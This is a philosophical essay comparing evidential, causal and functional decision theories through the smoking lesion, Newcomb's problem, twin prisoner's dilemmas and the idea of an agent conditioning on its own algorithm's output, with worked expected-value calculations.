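The second step follows from the rules for reading causal diagrams. Evidence can pass from X to another variable along a chain of arrows. A chain that starts by going up an arrow passes through one of X's inputs, and a known input blocks it, just as knowing the air pressure makes a barometer useless as evidence of a storm. A chain that starts by going down an arrow can turn upward again only at a variable about which the agent has evidence. The agent has conditioned only on inputs to X, and none of these are effects of X, so the only open chains lead from X to its effects.

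The fourth step would save a lot of work. The full diagram contains the agent and all the computation behind its decision, so it is far too large for the agent to reason about. A smoker who took this step could ignore her own brain and consider only the effects of smoking.

Christiano allowed non-physical causes in the diagram, so he didn't conclude that everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Two calculators multiplying the same numbers will show the same answer. Someone who hasn't worked out the product can learn what the second will show by looking at the first, even if she knows exactly how both were built. An agent with an identical copy is in a similar position, and Christiano thought an EDT agent would treat the facts about its decision as a cause of what the copy does.

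### The correction

The second and third steps are correct for an agent that knows Z. If part of Z is hidden, the agent can't carry out the first step, even if the diagram leaves that part out. In Christiano's words, the agent doesn't know the values in Z, "so there's no real reason to ignore those effects".

The argument fails when the agent doesn't know the hidden input H. EDT then weights each value h by P(h | x, o), but leaving out the upstream part of the diagram replaces that weight with P(h | o). The second and third steps don't justify this replacement, because they concern the expected utility of an act for a given h, which is the same under either weighting. The two weightings agree if the agent knows H. An agent who knows whether it has the lesion, for example, gives the lesion a weight of either 1 or 0. The shortcut gives it a weight of 0.2 for both acts, and using the same weight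 for both doesn't bring the agent any closer to knowing whether it has the lesion.

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think either set of weights can seem natural. The case for EDT's weights is that an agent who wants to know how well things will go if she smokes should consider only the possibilities in which she smokes, where the lesion has probability P(h | x, o). An EDT agent already accepts this reasoning, and missing information gives her no reason to abandon it.

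The shortcut can still make up for a different mistake, that of neglecting something the agent knows. A smoker who feels an urge but forgets to consider it will treat smoking as evidence of the lesion, although smoking gives no further evidence once she considers the urge. If she cuts the link, she will smoke, as EDT would have advised if she had remembered the urge.

### When the hidden input changes the best act

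So far, smoking has been ten points better than abstaining, with or without the lesion. Suppose instead that the lesion also determines whether a person enjoys smoking, and that nobody can tell until they try it. Smoking is worth +10 with the lesion and −10 without it. Everything else stays the same.

| How the agent treats the lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be present | −80 | −90 | Smoke |
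| Known to be absent | −20 | −10 | Abstain |
| Hidden, with the link cut | −32 | −26 | Abstain |
| Hidden, with EDT's weights | −50 | −14.7 | Abstain |

A fully informed agent would now smoke if it had the lesion and abstain if it didn't, so no single act matches its choice in both cases. Cutting the link leads everyone to abstain, including the 20% of people who have the lesion and would smoke if they knew it. If more than half of people had the lesion, cutting the link would lead everyone to smoke. As with Treutlein's robots, this is a problem for the idea that CDT makes up for missing inputs. EDT doesn't match the informed agent's choices either, but it doesn't need to, because its weights are supposed to reflect the agent's evidence, including the evidence from the act.

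*Egan and Agents* discusses a better-known case of this kind, from the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he cares much more about staying alive, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. He should press it if he knows that he isn't a psychopath, but not if he knows that he is.

Suppose Paul values a world without psychopaths at 20, his own death at −100, and leaving things as they are at 0. He puts the probability that he is a psychopath at 5% overall and 90% if he presses the button. If we ignore what pressing reveals about him, it is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14, so he should press. According to EDT, pressing is worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 100 = −88, so he shouldn't. Most people side with EDT here. Ignoring the evidence from pressing looks reckless, because whether Paul is a psychopath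 determines whether the button kills him.

*Egan and Agents* aims for a rule under which Paul should not press but people may still smoke in the lesion case. When a feature is causally independent of the acts, the agent should replace its conditional probabilities with "fictive" ones that are the same for every act, by default the average of the originals. For instance, Coco has a 90% chance of being in a pre-migraine state if he eats chocolate and a 20% chance if he doesn't. The state always leads to a migraine, which is worth −100, and eating the chocolate is worth 1. EDT gives −89 for eating and −20 for abstaining. With the average of 55% for both acts, the values are −54 and −55, so Coco eats the chocolate.

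Suppose the probability for Paul is 4% if he doesn't press. The average is then 47%, pressing is worth about −36, and he doesn't press. Equal weights alone don't give this answer, since cutting the link also uses equal weights but leads him to press. The answer depends on the averaging, and the paper also allows an agent to raise the fictive probability out of caution. It is hard to see why Paul should base his choice on 47%, when he doesn't believe that figure now and won't believe it whichever act he performs. An agent that decides to hold a hidden input fixed still needs a reason for the weights it uses.

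### Deferring to a better-informed self

The shortcut has a better defense in the original example, where smoking is always worth +10. Both of the agent's better-informed selves would smoke, so the agent doesn't need to settle on any weights. People generally do well to follow an adviser who shares their goals and knows more than they do, and here the agent already knows what the advice would be.

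But the same defense also supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as does the signal from the friend who helped fill them. An evidential theorist who defends smoking in this way must also take both boxes or explain why the two cases differ. EDT provides no such explanation, because in both cases the act is evidence about an earlier state that matters to the agent.

Causal theorists readily accept both conclusions. They think a better-informed adviser is right to hold fixed whatever the agent can't affect. Kment defends a related view in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. On this view, an option's value depends on the probability of a good outcome in possible situations where the agent takes that option and everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. Her decision doesn't causally affect the lesion or the contents of the box.

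*Egan and Agents* uses an argument about belief to support holding such facts fixed. A smoker who follows EDT gives the lesion a probability of 50% when she considers smoking and 6% when she considers abstaining. But she knows that she either has it or doesn't, whatever she does. So she values the acts differently because of a difference she knows doesn't exist.

An evidential theorist can answer that the two probabilities don't imply any such difference. The smoker should assign one if she learns that she smoked and the other if she learns that she abstained. Each matches the actual frequencies, so neither is a mistake. The disagreement is about whether she should use both to compare the acts.

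Evidential theorists also have their own rule for when to follow the adviser. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, they can give the states the same weights for every act if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. The lesion is not independent of smoking, because choosing to smoke is evidence that the agent's better-informed self would be the one with the lesion. The advice about what to do in each case leaves this evidence out.

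A causal theorist may insist that the one-boxer would have done better by taking both boxes. In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) imagine an evidentialist, Devi, who denies this. She says that if she had taken both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have been poorer. Devi and the causal theorist disagree about whether she should hold the prediction fixed when she imagines choosing differently, as the causal theorist thinks she should.

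Price and Liu think Devi has no such answer in the smoking case. People who gave up smoking only to lower their probability of cancer would have the harmful gene as often as smokers do, and would miss the pleasure of smoking. This is correct if the gene works through a desire for cigarettes. But if the correlation persists whatever people's reasons are, as it does in the example here, those who abstain do have the lesion less often. Devi could then say that if she had smoked, she would have had the lesion. That is much harder to believe than her claim about the predictor, especially if people are born with the lesion.

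### Would an evidential agent want to know?

An EDT agent does not want to become its better-informed self, which weakens the appeal to that self. It turns down a free scan for the lesion and pays to keep the opaque box closed. It would refuse the scan even in the modified example, where the result would affect its choice. After a scan, it would smoke if it had the lesion and abstain if it didn't, which is worth 0.2 × (−80) + 0.8 × (−10) = −24. Refusing the scan and abstaining is worth −14.7. An agent that cuts the link expects −26 without the scan, so it would give up as much as two points to have it.

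Isaacs and Levinstein defend EDT to some extent on this point. In their version, Optional Newcomb, keeping the opaque box closed costs $1. The agent would prefer to bind its later self to taking one box whatever it saw, but it can't, so it pays to keep its later self ignorant. This seems sensible if one-boxing is right. It also explains why the agent needn't defer to its better-informed self, whose decision to take both boxes would be bad news.

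An EDT agent may still want to learn how strong the link is. Suppose the smoker in the original example thinks there is an even chance that the lesion doesn't influence the choices of people who deliberate as she does. With the link, smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −14.7. Without it, smoking is worth −16 and abstaining −26. If she can't find out whether the link exists, she values smoking at −28 and abstaining at −20.4, so she abstains. If a study could tell her first, she would abstain if there was a link and smoke if there wasn't, which is worth −15.4. She would therefore give up as much as five points for the study, although she would refuse a free scan.

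Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* examines this kind of information for agents whose choices are evidence about each other's. Suppose two agents can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Paying makes it 50 percentage points more probable that the other agent pays too if a certain fact holds, and 10 points more probable if it doesn't. Paying is then worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 if the fact holds and 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70 if it doesn't. If the fact is as likely to hold as not, paying without checking loses 10 cents on average, while checking first and paying only if the fact holds gains an average of 25 cents before the cost of checking. Both agents will therefore check if checking is cheap enough.

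The results are stranger when the evidence runs in only one direction. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Carol's, and Carol's is evidence about Alice's, but not the other way round. Each of them can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice does best to pay Carol, the person whose choice is evidence about her own, because if Bob does the same, he will pay Alice.

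Now suppose that each of these three links has a 50% chance of being perfect and a 50% chance of not existing, and that it costs 10 cents to find out about one of them. Finnveden compares three rules that Alice could follow:

| When Alice pays Carol | Expected cost | Expected receipts | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Only if Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
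| Only if Carol's choice is evidence about Alice's | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Alice's choice of a rule is evidence that Bob follows the matching one. Under the second rule, Bob pays her only if his choice is evidence about Carol's, which doesn't help Alice. Under the third rule, he pays her only if her choice is evidence about his, and those are the only cases where her choice could affect what she expects from him. So Alice should investigate whether her choice depends on Carol's, not whether Bob's depends on hers. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and is still puzzled by it.

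These results assume that nobody can predict or observe anyone else's choice. Under this assumption, checking may reveal a stronger or weaker link, but it doesn't weaken the link on average. Looking inside the opaque box, by contrast, always removes the link. Even so, Finnveden expects that an agent facing Newcomb's problem would want to know whether the predictor was accurate.

### Paying to make bad news less informative

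In Optional Newcomb, the agent's payment affects a later choice. In Isaacs and Levinstein's case Torture, EDT recommends paying for better news even though nothing else depends on it. John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in which a light flashes red or green. The light has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails, and a 90% chance of being green if the coin landed heads.

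Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure the light in any later round is red too. His captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. In one version, a second coin flip determines which of the two lights is bright and which is dim.

Imagine 2,000 prisoners in John's position, half of whom the captors will torture. Some of them see a dim red light:

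| | Prisoners facing torture | Prisoners facing release | Probability of torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| If they never pay | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| If they always pay | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |

Paying changes 45 dim lights from green to red in each group. A red light is then weaker evidence of torture, so once John has seen one, his payment is good news. If he cares enough about avoiding torture, he should pay according to EDT. But the captors torture 1,000 of the 2,000 prisoners whether or not the prisoners pay.

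This makes Torture a harder case for EDT than Newcomb's problem. One-boxers end up richer, and in the lesion example people who abstain end up healthier, but the prisoners who pay get nothing for their money. Isaacs and Levinstein compare them to a migraine patient who pays a company to mix false warnings with the real ones, so that each warning will be less alarming. EDT wouldn't recommend buying false warnings for the future, but learning that one had bought some in the past would be good news. John pays now because paying is evidence that he also paid earlier.

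Making one light bright and the other dim avoids a possible objection. Some philosophers hold that when John sees red, he learns only that he sees red at least once. On that view, if the lights were equally bright, he would put the probability of torture at about 84% whether or not he paid, so under EDT he should keep his dollar. If the two lights always differ in brightness, John can't have the same experience twice, and the objection doesn't apply.

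Isaacs and Levinstein also claim that the tickle defense can't help here, because the evidence comes from John's actual choice, not from any urge he feels. This seems too quick. When John pays, he learns that he is someone who pays whenever he sees red, and this disposition is a hidden input to his choice. If he already knew about it, he would know how seriously to take a red light, and he would learn nothing more about the coin from paying. Isaacs and Levinstein accept in a footnote that EDT would probably give different advice if it required a ratifiable choice, though they are skeptical of that requirement.

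The case still shows that evidence about a hidden input can lead an EDT agent to pay for something useless. Before the first light, John himself would have seen that paying could only cost him money, because the probability of torture was 50% whether he was going to pay or not.

### Is an "input" already a causal notion?

Some readers objected that Christiano had tacitly brought causation into EDT. The inputs to a decision are its parents in a causal diagram, and probabilities alone don't determine which variables those are. For example, the diagrams A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same statistical relationships. An agent that has to condition on its inputs would therefore seem to need causal knowledge that EDT doesn't provide.

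Christiano replied that the two diagrams differ once the agent includes its own decision. In decision → A → B → C, the decision is evidence about all three variables, but in decision → A ← B ← C, it is evidence only about A, as when someone pushes down a barometer's needle. Another defender added that the only inputs are the agent's observations and its way of making decisions, and that every decision theory needs both.

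These replies are convincing for the known inputs. An EDT agent conditions on everything it knows, without having to separate the causes of its decision from the rest. But the replies don't work for hidden inputs. If the lesion influences the decision, the decision is evidence about the lesion, just as it would be if smoking caused the lesion. The agent can't tell from its beliefs about its own decision whether the lesion influences the decision or smoking causes the lesion.

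An agent that uses the shortcut reasons as if it knew things it doesn't know, so it needs a rule for which things to include. The rule must leave out the exam result, because the student who reasoned as if she knew whether she would pass decided not to study. But it must include the lesion, so it has to separate what influences a decision from what the decision influences. The critics were therefore right about the shortcut. EDT with its usual weights, P(h | x, o), doesn't need this distinction, so Christiano's correction also removes the best reason for the charge.

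Price and Liu question the assumption behind the charge, that facts about causes come first and rational choice has to follow them. They use an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who imagined finding that whenever he said "Click!" before opening an envelope, it did not contain a bill. Dummett thought that after months of this, with no ordinary explanation, it would be rational to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a small fee for each "Click!". A causal theorist will advise him to save his money, since the envelope already either contains a bill or doesn't.

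They then ask the causal theorist what makes something a cause. If the answer is independent of rational choice, for example that causes never come after their effects, the causal theorist has to explain why someone who keeps avoiding bills should care. If causes are defined as whatever it makes sense to bring about for the sake of something else, the causal theorist has to settle whether it makes sense to say "Click!" before deciding whether saying it is a cause. Christiano similarly held that people developed the concept of causation to make and understand decisions.

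A causal theorist can reply to the first half of this dilemma that an act with no effect on the envelope can't keep bills out of it. Most people would find that a good enough reason not to pay, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a reliable sign of a good outcome is itself worth paying for. The smoker's choice of weights depends on the same disagreement. Her causal diagram shows that the lesion came before her decision, but it gives her no reason to use P(h | o) when she has the evidence to use P(h | x, o).

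## Conditioning on the output of one's own algorithm

Under Christiano's correction, the smoker still uses EDT's usual weights and so is still advised to abstain. But in the same comment, on his post *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, he mentioned a way for some agents to avoid the problem. He wrote that it is "fine if you use any algorithm A that conditions on A() = X", although he found discussing algorithms that use facts without knowing them "very messy".

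Here A is the agent's decision algorithm. The empty brackets mean that it takes no further input, and A() = X is the statement that it outputs X. Christiano left it at one sentence, but he presumably had something like this procedure in mind:

1. A contains a complete description of itself.
2. For each act x, A computes E[U | A() = x], the expected utility given that A outputs x.
3. A outputs the x with the highest value.

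The first step is possible, although it looks circular because a complete description of A has to include the description. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to write programs that contain and use accurate descriptions of themselves, a technique known as quining. A only needs a way to refer to its output and doesn't have to know what that output will be.

In the second step, the agent conditions on a mathematical statement about a program, whereas an ordinary EDT agent conditions on a physical act. The statement is necessarily true or necessarily false, but the agent can be uncertain which until the calculation is finished, just as a mathematician can be fairly confident of a conjecture that nobody has proved.

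### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Christiano described his view of causation as essentially the one that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, set out in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). He also took his example of the two calculators from Yudkowsky, who contrasts them with dice. Someone who knows the complete physical state of two dice, one about to roll in Mongolia and the other on Neptune, learns nothing more about the second by seeing how the first lands. If the dice are replaced by two calculators about to do the same multiplication, seeing the first one's answer does tell her what the second will show, unless she has already done the multiplication herself. She knows all the physical facts about the calculators but hasn't worked out everything that follows from them.

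Yudkowsky represents this by adding a point for the result of the multiplication to the causal diagram, with an arrow to each screen. He claims only that uncertainty about a calculation behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, not that the result physically affects the calculators. He treats an agent's decision in the same way, with a point for the output of its decision algorithm and arrows from there to the act and to any copy or prediction of it. Altair (2013) explains in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* that an agent using timeless decision theory deletes any arrows into the point for its algorithm's output, as CDT does with an act, and compares what follows from each possible output.

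Wei Dai doubted that Yudkowsky would publish soon, so he posted his own proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, on LessWrong in August 2009. He imagines a program S that receives an input and computes what would follow if it returned Y. Any program that calls S with the same input would then receive Y, and a differently written program that always gives the same answers as S would also return Y for that input. Dai treats the whole universe as a program that contains S, and has S return whatever makes that program's run turn out best. To work out what depends on its answer, S calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Dai left for others to design.

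Readers came to call his proposal updateless decision theory. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one whose policy is best according to its prior beliefs. Relying on prior beliefs matters only for algorithms that take inputs.

Functional decision theory (FDT) developed from both proposals. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) have the agent ask which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. *On Functional Decision Theory* traces their argument to the view that a pattern of behavior is rational if it is good for the agent. Like timeless decision theory, FDT *intervenes* on the output, whereas Christiano's agent *conditions* on it. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention conditioning as "an evidential version of FDT", which they didn't adopt because they had no definition of probabilities conditional on a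 false statement about the algorithm's output.

### What the output is evidence of

An agent that takes no further input can base its decision only on what is already in its code: its beliefs, its desires and its rule for combining them. If it can read and understand its code, all of these belong to the known inputs O. The agent doesn't yet know what decision they produce, so its output can be evidence about anything that depends on the same calculation, such as a copy of the agent or a prediction based on its code. But the output shouldn't be further evidence about whatever produced the code, because the agent has already taken the code into account.

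So far this resembles the tickle defense, in which Eells had the agent condition on her own beliefs and desires. He thought this would lead an evidential agent to smoke and to take both boxes. He assumed that the act was evidence about the state only through a common cause, which the agent's beliefs and desires screened off from the act. That assumption can hold for a lesion, but it fails for a predictor that works out what the agent's beliefs and desires imply. The agent can know her beliefs and desires without having worked out their implications, just as the woman can know both calculators perfectly without having done the multiplication.

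If this is right, an evidential agent can smoke in the smoking lesion case and still take only one box in Newcomb's problem. In the debate over deferring to a better-informed self, evidential theorists could not explain why the two cases should differ. This argument gives them an explanation, at least for agents that understand their own code.

### Three lesions

Whether the explanation works depends on how the lesion is connected to the algorithm. In the original example, 20% of people have the lesion. The probability of cancer is 0.9 with the lesion and 0.1 without it. Smoking has a utility of +10, and cancer has a utility of −100.

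**A lesion that affects the preference in the code.** Suppose every agent's code has a line that sets the value of smoking to either +10 or −1. The lesion makes +10 more common and changes nothing else. Of every 100 agents, 20 have the lesion. The line is +10 in 16 of those 20 and in 16 of the other 80.

An agent that finds the +10 line in its code gives the lesion a probability of 50% before it considers either output, and neither output changes that probability. It smokes because outputting "smoke" is worth 10 − 50 = −40 and outputting "abstain" is worth −50. An agent that finds the −1 line gives the lesion a probability of about 6%. It abstains because it values smoking at −15.7 and abstaining at −14.7.

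The population now has the same statistics as in the original example, so the correlation doesn't disappear when everyone follows the procedure. But an agent with the +10 line compares −40 with −50, whereas the original agent compared −40 with −14.7. The figure of −14.7 describes abstainers, who have a different line in their code. An agent with the +10 line also has no reason to refuse a free scan, because it would smoke whatever the result and expects −40 with or without the scan.

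**A lesion that moves the hand.** Suppose instead that everyone has the same code and values smoking at +10. The lesion doesn't affect the calculation, but if A outputs "abstain", the hand of a person with the lesion still reaches for a cigarette half the time.

The output is not evidence of the lesion, because the lesion's probability is 20% whichever output A gives. Outputting "smoke" is worth 10 − 26 = −16. Outputting "abstain" is worth 1 − 26 = −25, where the 1 comes from the one person in ten who smokes regardless. So A outputs "smoke".

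An agent that conditions on the act can reach the opposite conclusion. If everyone has decided to abstain, the only people who smoke are those whose hands the lesion has moved. Smoking is then worth −80 and abstaining about −19, so everyone has a reason to go on abstaining. Yudkowsky and Soares give a simpler example of the same problem. An agent can take $1 or $100, and very rarely a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she decided, after which she needs a $1,000 check-up. If she is nearly certain to take the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, so an EDT agent takes the $1. Conditioning on the output of her algorithm avoids this, because if it outputs "$100", she almost certainly gets $100 and needs no check-up.

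**A lesion that depends on A's output.** An experimenter copies the agent's code, A, runs it, and gives the agent the lesion if and only if the copy outputs "smoke". A's output is now conclusive evidence of whether the agent has the lesion. Outputting "smoke" is worth 10 − 90 = −80 and outputting "abstain" is worth −10, so A outputs "abstain".

| How the lesion is connected to A | P(lesion) if A outputs "smoke" / "abstain" | Value of "smoke" / "abstain" | Output |
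|---|---|---|---|
| It writes the +10 line | 50% / 50% | −40 / −50 | Smoke |
| It moves the hand afterwards | 20% / 20% | −16 / −25 | Smoke |
| The experimenter ran A | 100% / 0% | −80 / −10 | Abstain |

These answers seem right. Abstaining in the experimenter's case isn't just managing the news, since agents whose code outputs "abstain" really do stay healthy.

Yudkowsky separates Newcomb's problem from the lesion by asking whether a *causal* agent would want to bind itself in advance, and this test gives the same answers. Before the experimenter runs the copy, a causal agent would bind itself to abstain, because doing so prevents the lesion. If the lesion instead sets its preferences or moves its hand, the agent would never bind itself to abstain, since this would only deprive it of the pleasure of smoking.

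### The predictor and the twin

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor takes the place of the experimenter. If A outputs "one box", there is a 99% chance that the opaque box is full, and if A outputs "both", there is a 1% chance. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, as before, so A outputs "one box".

Yudkowsky describes a way to build such a predictor. Andy is a human mind running on a computer. The experimenters copy him at seven in the morning, give the copy the choice, and fill the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. Andy chooses at eight. Even an observer who knew Andy's complete state at seven could learn what he would do by watching the copy.

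Yudkowsky then imagines Bob, a causal theorist who has watched a thousand of these games. When another player takes one box, Bob expects the box to be full, but on his own turn he assumes his choice is no evidence of what is in the box. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should use one diagram for everyone else and another for himself, especially since the second requires him to imagine the same calculation giving two different results.

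A causal theorist can answer that Bob's beliefs about himself can be the same as his beliefs about anyone else, and that he can expect to find an empty box after taking both. On this view, Bob uses a different diagram only to work out what his act would *cause*, and the normal way to do that is to imagine changing one thing while holding the past fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this amounts to imagining a working calculator that shows the wrong sum. That seems a fair description, but it won't persuade the causal theorist that he shouldn't reason this way. An evidential theorist doesn't need the reply, because she doesn't hold the prediction fixed.

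The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way if both prisoners run A. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both prisoners do whatever A outputs, so outputting "cooperate" is worth $1,000,000 and outputting "defect" is worth $1,000. Eells's prisoner, who knew his own beliefs and desires, defected because he thought his choice could tell him nothing more about his twin. But if he hasn't yet worked out which choice his beliefs and desires lead to, he doesn't know which choice his twin's lead to either.

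### Conditioning on an output and intervening on it

Christiano's agent and an FDT agent have agreed in every case so far. The mechanised causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues help show where they can differ. Besides the decision D, these graphs have a node D̃ for the agent's decision rule. When the agent has nothing to observe, its decision rule is just an output, so D̃ corresponds to A().

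In the causal graph of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from D̃ to the decision D, and a chain of arrows runs from D̃ through the predictor's method to the prediction. The decision and the prediction determine the payoff. An EDT agent conditions on D, which is evidence about D̃ and therefore about the prediction. A CDT agent intervenes on D, which deletes the arrow from D̃, so the prediction doesn't change. An FDT agent intervenes on D̃, which affects both the decision and the prediction. Conditioning on D̃ gives the same result as intervening on it, because no arrow points into D̃.

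The results differ if something that matters to the agent influences D̃. The agent with the +10 line knew which line to look at. Suppose instead that the lesion makes thousands of small changes throughout the code, and that 80% of the altered programs output "smoke", compared with 20% of the others. The agent can read every line of its code but can't tell whether the lesion has altered it. The graph now has arrows from the lesion to both D̃ and cancer.

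If such an agent learned that A outputs "smoke", it would conclude that its code was probably one of the altered ones. Conditioning on the output therefore gives the lesion a probability of 50% if the output is "smoke" and 6% if it is "abstain". The expected values of smoking and abstaining are then −40 and −14.7, so the agent abstains. Intervening on the output instead deletes the arrow from the lesion to the output, so the lesion's probability stays at 20% for either output. The expected values become −16 and −26, so the agent smokes.

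These are the same numbers as in the original smoking lesion, and the same dispute between EDT and CDT arises, now about the output instead of the act. The agent knows its code in one sense, but it doesn't know what the code implies. Because of this ignorance, the output is evidence about the lesion, just as it was evidence about the predictor. So Christiano's procedure solves the problem of hidden inputs only if the agent also understands how those inputs shaped its code.

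One can object, as Demski did to the original lesion, that if every program follows the procedure correctly, they will all abstain and the correlation will disappear. But the correlation can persist if the lesion makes some programs miscalculate and no program can be sure that its own calculation is correct. People with brain lesions might well be in this position.

Intervening on D̃ also differs from conditioning on it in the twin dilemma, where the result of intervening depends on what one imagines changing. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish a *physical* graph, in which the twins' shared source code is a common cause of their two decision rules, from a *logical* graph, in which one twin's rule depends on the other's. Intervening on D̃ in the physical graph changes how the code runs in one prisoner only, so he defects. Intervening in the logical graph changes how it runs everywhere,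 so he cooperates. In both graphs, his rule is evidence about his twin's, so conditioning on D̃ leads him to cooperate.

| What the agent does | Newcomb's problem | Twin dilemma | Lesion spread through the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the act (EDT) | One box | Cooperate | Abstain |
| Intervenes on the act (CDT) | Both boxes | Defect | Smoke |
| Conditions on the output | One box | Cooperate | Abstain |
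| Intervenes on the output, physical graph | One box | Defect | Smoke |
| Intervenes on the output, logical graph (FDT) | One box | Cooperate | Smoke |

Many people would like to give the answers in the last row. FDT gives them only if it has a graph showing what depends on the output and what is merely correlated with it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody yet knows how to construct such a graph from observation and experiment, and they call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. In their treatment of the lesion, they draw no arrow from the algorithm to the cancer. This is surely correct for a lesion, but it relies on the reader's sense of what depends on what.

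MacDermott and colleagues therefore see an advantage in conditioning on the decision rule, since the agent then needs only probabilities. They think its choices differ from FDT's only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly posed, such as the smoking lesion, and they call the approach "probably an adequate substitute for FDT". An evidential theorist can accept this, but she can't also claim that the procedure has solved every version of the lesion.

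### Agents that don't know their code

Demski's robots can't follow the procedure as it stands, because their decision modules use a preference that their epistemic modules can't access. This is a good example of what Christiano found messy.

Yudkowsky and Soares give FDT's answer for an agent like this, who can't tell whether she has the lesion that makes people love smoking. She imagines changing the output of the algorithm that smoke-lovers run. This changes what she does if she is a smoke-lover, but makes no difference if she isn't, because she then runs another algorithm. So smoking is better for her by the value of smoking times the probability that she is a smoke-lover.

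An evidential agent can make the same calculation if it conditions on the output of a *named* algorithm. Let L be the algorithm that smoke-lovers run, and suppose that the other robots always abstain. With Demski's payoffs, L() = "smoke" is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 0 = −45 and L() = "abstain" is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50. With Treutlein's payoffs, L() = "smoke" is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and L() = "abstain" is worth 0. So the smoke-lover smokes, as it would if it knew its type, both in Demski's version, where EDT failed, and in Treutlein's, where CDT failed.

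This works because "L outputs 'smoke'" is no evidence that a given robot runs L, whereas "the algorithm *I* run outputs 'smoke'" is strong evidence that it does. But a robot that doesn't know which algorithm it runs has no obvious way to choose L to ask about. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the agent intervenes on the right algorithm without being able to tell which one it is. In Demski's design, the decision module would have to query the epistemic module about L, and the epistemic module could then infer the robot's type from the query. The robot would smoke in that case too, but only because it had learned its own type, which it was supposed not to know.

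People are in a worse position than the robots because they don't have a listing of their own code. Someone who has only a rough idea of how she makes decisions can condition on "whatever procedure I follow will lead me to smoke", but this is evidence about which procedure she follows, and therefore about the lesion. She has the same problem as the woman who read her urges correctly 95% of the time and abstained because of the remaining 5%. Conditioning on her algorithm's output gives her a clearer idea of what she would need to know, but doesn't help her learn it.

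### Where an algorithm ends

The procedure also assumes that there is a fact about which algorithm an agent runs. Altair mentions a calculator with a faulty carrying mechanism. One could describe it as a multiplier that sometimes fails or as a machine that perfectly computes a slightly different function, and both descriptions fit everything it does.

How we describe the algorithm can change the advice. The lesion that moves the hand acts after the calculation has finished, so the output is not evidence of the lesion, and A outputs "smoke". But suppose we count the nerves that move the hand as part of the algorithm. People with the lesion then unknowingly run a different algorithm from everyone else, and the output of this larger algorithm is the act itself. If everyone has decided to abstain, smoking is worth −80 and abstaining about −19, so the advice is to abstain.

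The best reply is that A should be the calculation that compares the options. That calculation can settle its own result but not what the nerves do afterwards, so it makes sense to treat only its result as open. A program's self-description shows where A ends, but it is harder to say when a person has finished comparing, especially if an urge can affect both how she compares the options and what her hand does.

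The reply also covers only the agent's own algorithm. To know what its output is evidence of, the agent has to recognize the same calculation elsewhere. According to Altair, an agent using timeless decision theory would find every point in a large causal diagram that results from a calculation, group the points that result from the same calculation, and add a new point above each group. He lists this as an open problem because nobody has a method for telling which parts of the world run the same or similar calculations.

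### Similar algorithms

Real predictors and opponents rarely run an exact copy of anyone's algorithm, but they don't always need to, because a fast calculation can reliably give the same result as a slow one. Yudkowsky recalls the story that the young Gauss, told by his teacher to add the numbers from 1 to 100, saw at once that the answer was 5,050.

A predictor might also run many rough copies of the agent. Suppose Andy chooses in a room with green walls, and the predictor runs a million copies of him in rooms of other colors. If 999 in every 1,000 take one box, the predictor can be 99.9% confident that Andy will too, since he has no reason to care about the color of the walls. Yudkowsky suggests representing such a predictor with an arrow from Andy's calculation to the prediction and a probability that the two match. An evidential agent needs only this probability, so it can leave open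 whether the predictor "really" runs A.

The agent still has to get the probability from somewhere, and its choice can depend on it. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting alone is worth 4, mutual cooperation 3, mutual defection 2 and cooperating alone 1. Let s be the probability that the opponent runs A. Otherwise, the opponent cooperates with some probability c that has nothing to do with A. Then:

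- A() = "cooperate" is worth 3s + (1 − s)(1 + 2c).
- A() = "defect" is worth 2s + (1 − s)(2 + 2c).

The difference is 2s − 1 regardless of c, so A should cooperate if the opponent is more likely than not to run the same algorithm. A tiny correlation was enough with Newcomb's payoffs, but here the agent needs a fairly good estimate of how alike the two players are. Two people who have read the same books on decision theory might honestly disagree about whether s is 40% or 60%.

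Sometimes the players' beliefs about the link help to create it. *Anthropic Decision Theory* calls these beliefs "self-confirming linkings", which are true if the players believe them. Suppose two similar players both believe their outputs will match. They both cooperate, and their outputs do match. If they instead believe their outputs are unrelated, they both defect, and neither sees any evidence that cooperating would have gone better. Watching such players wouldn't show which belief they should have started with.

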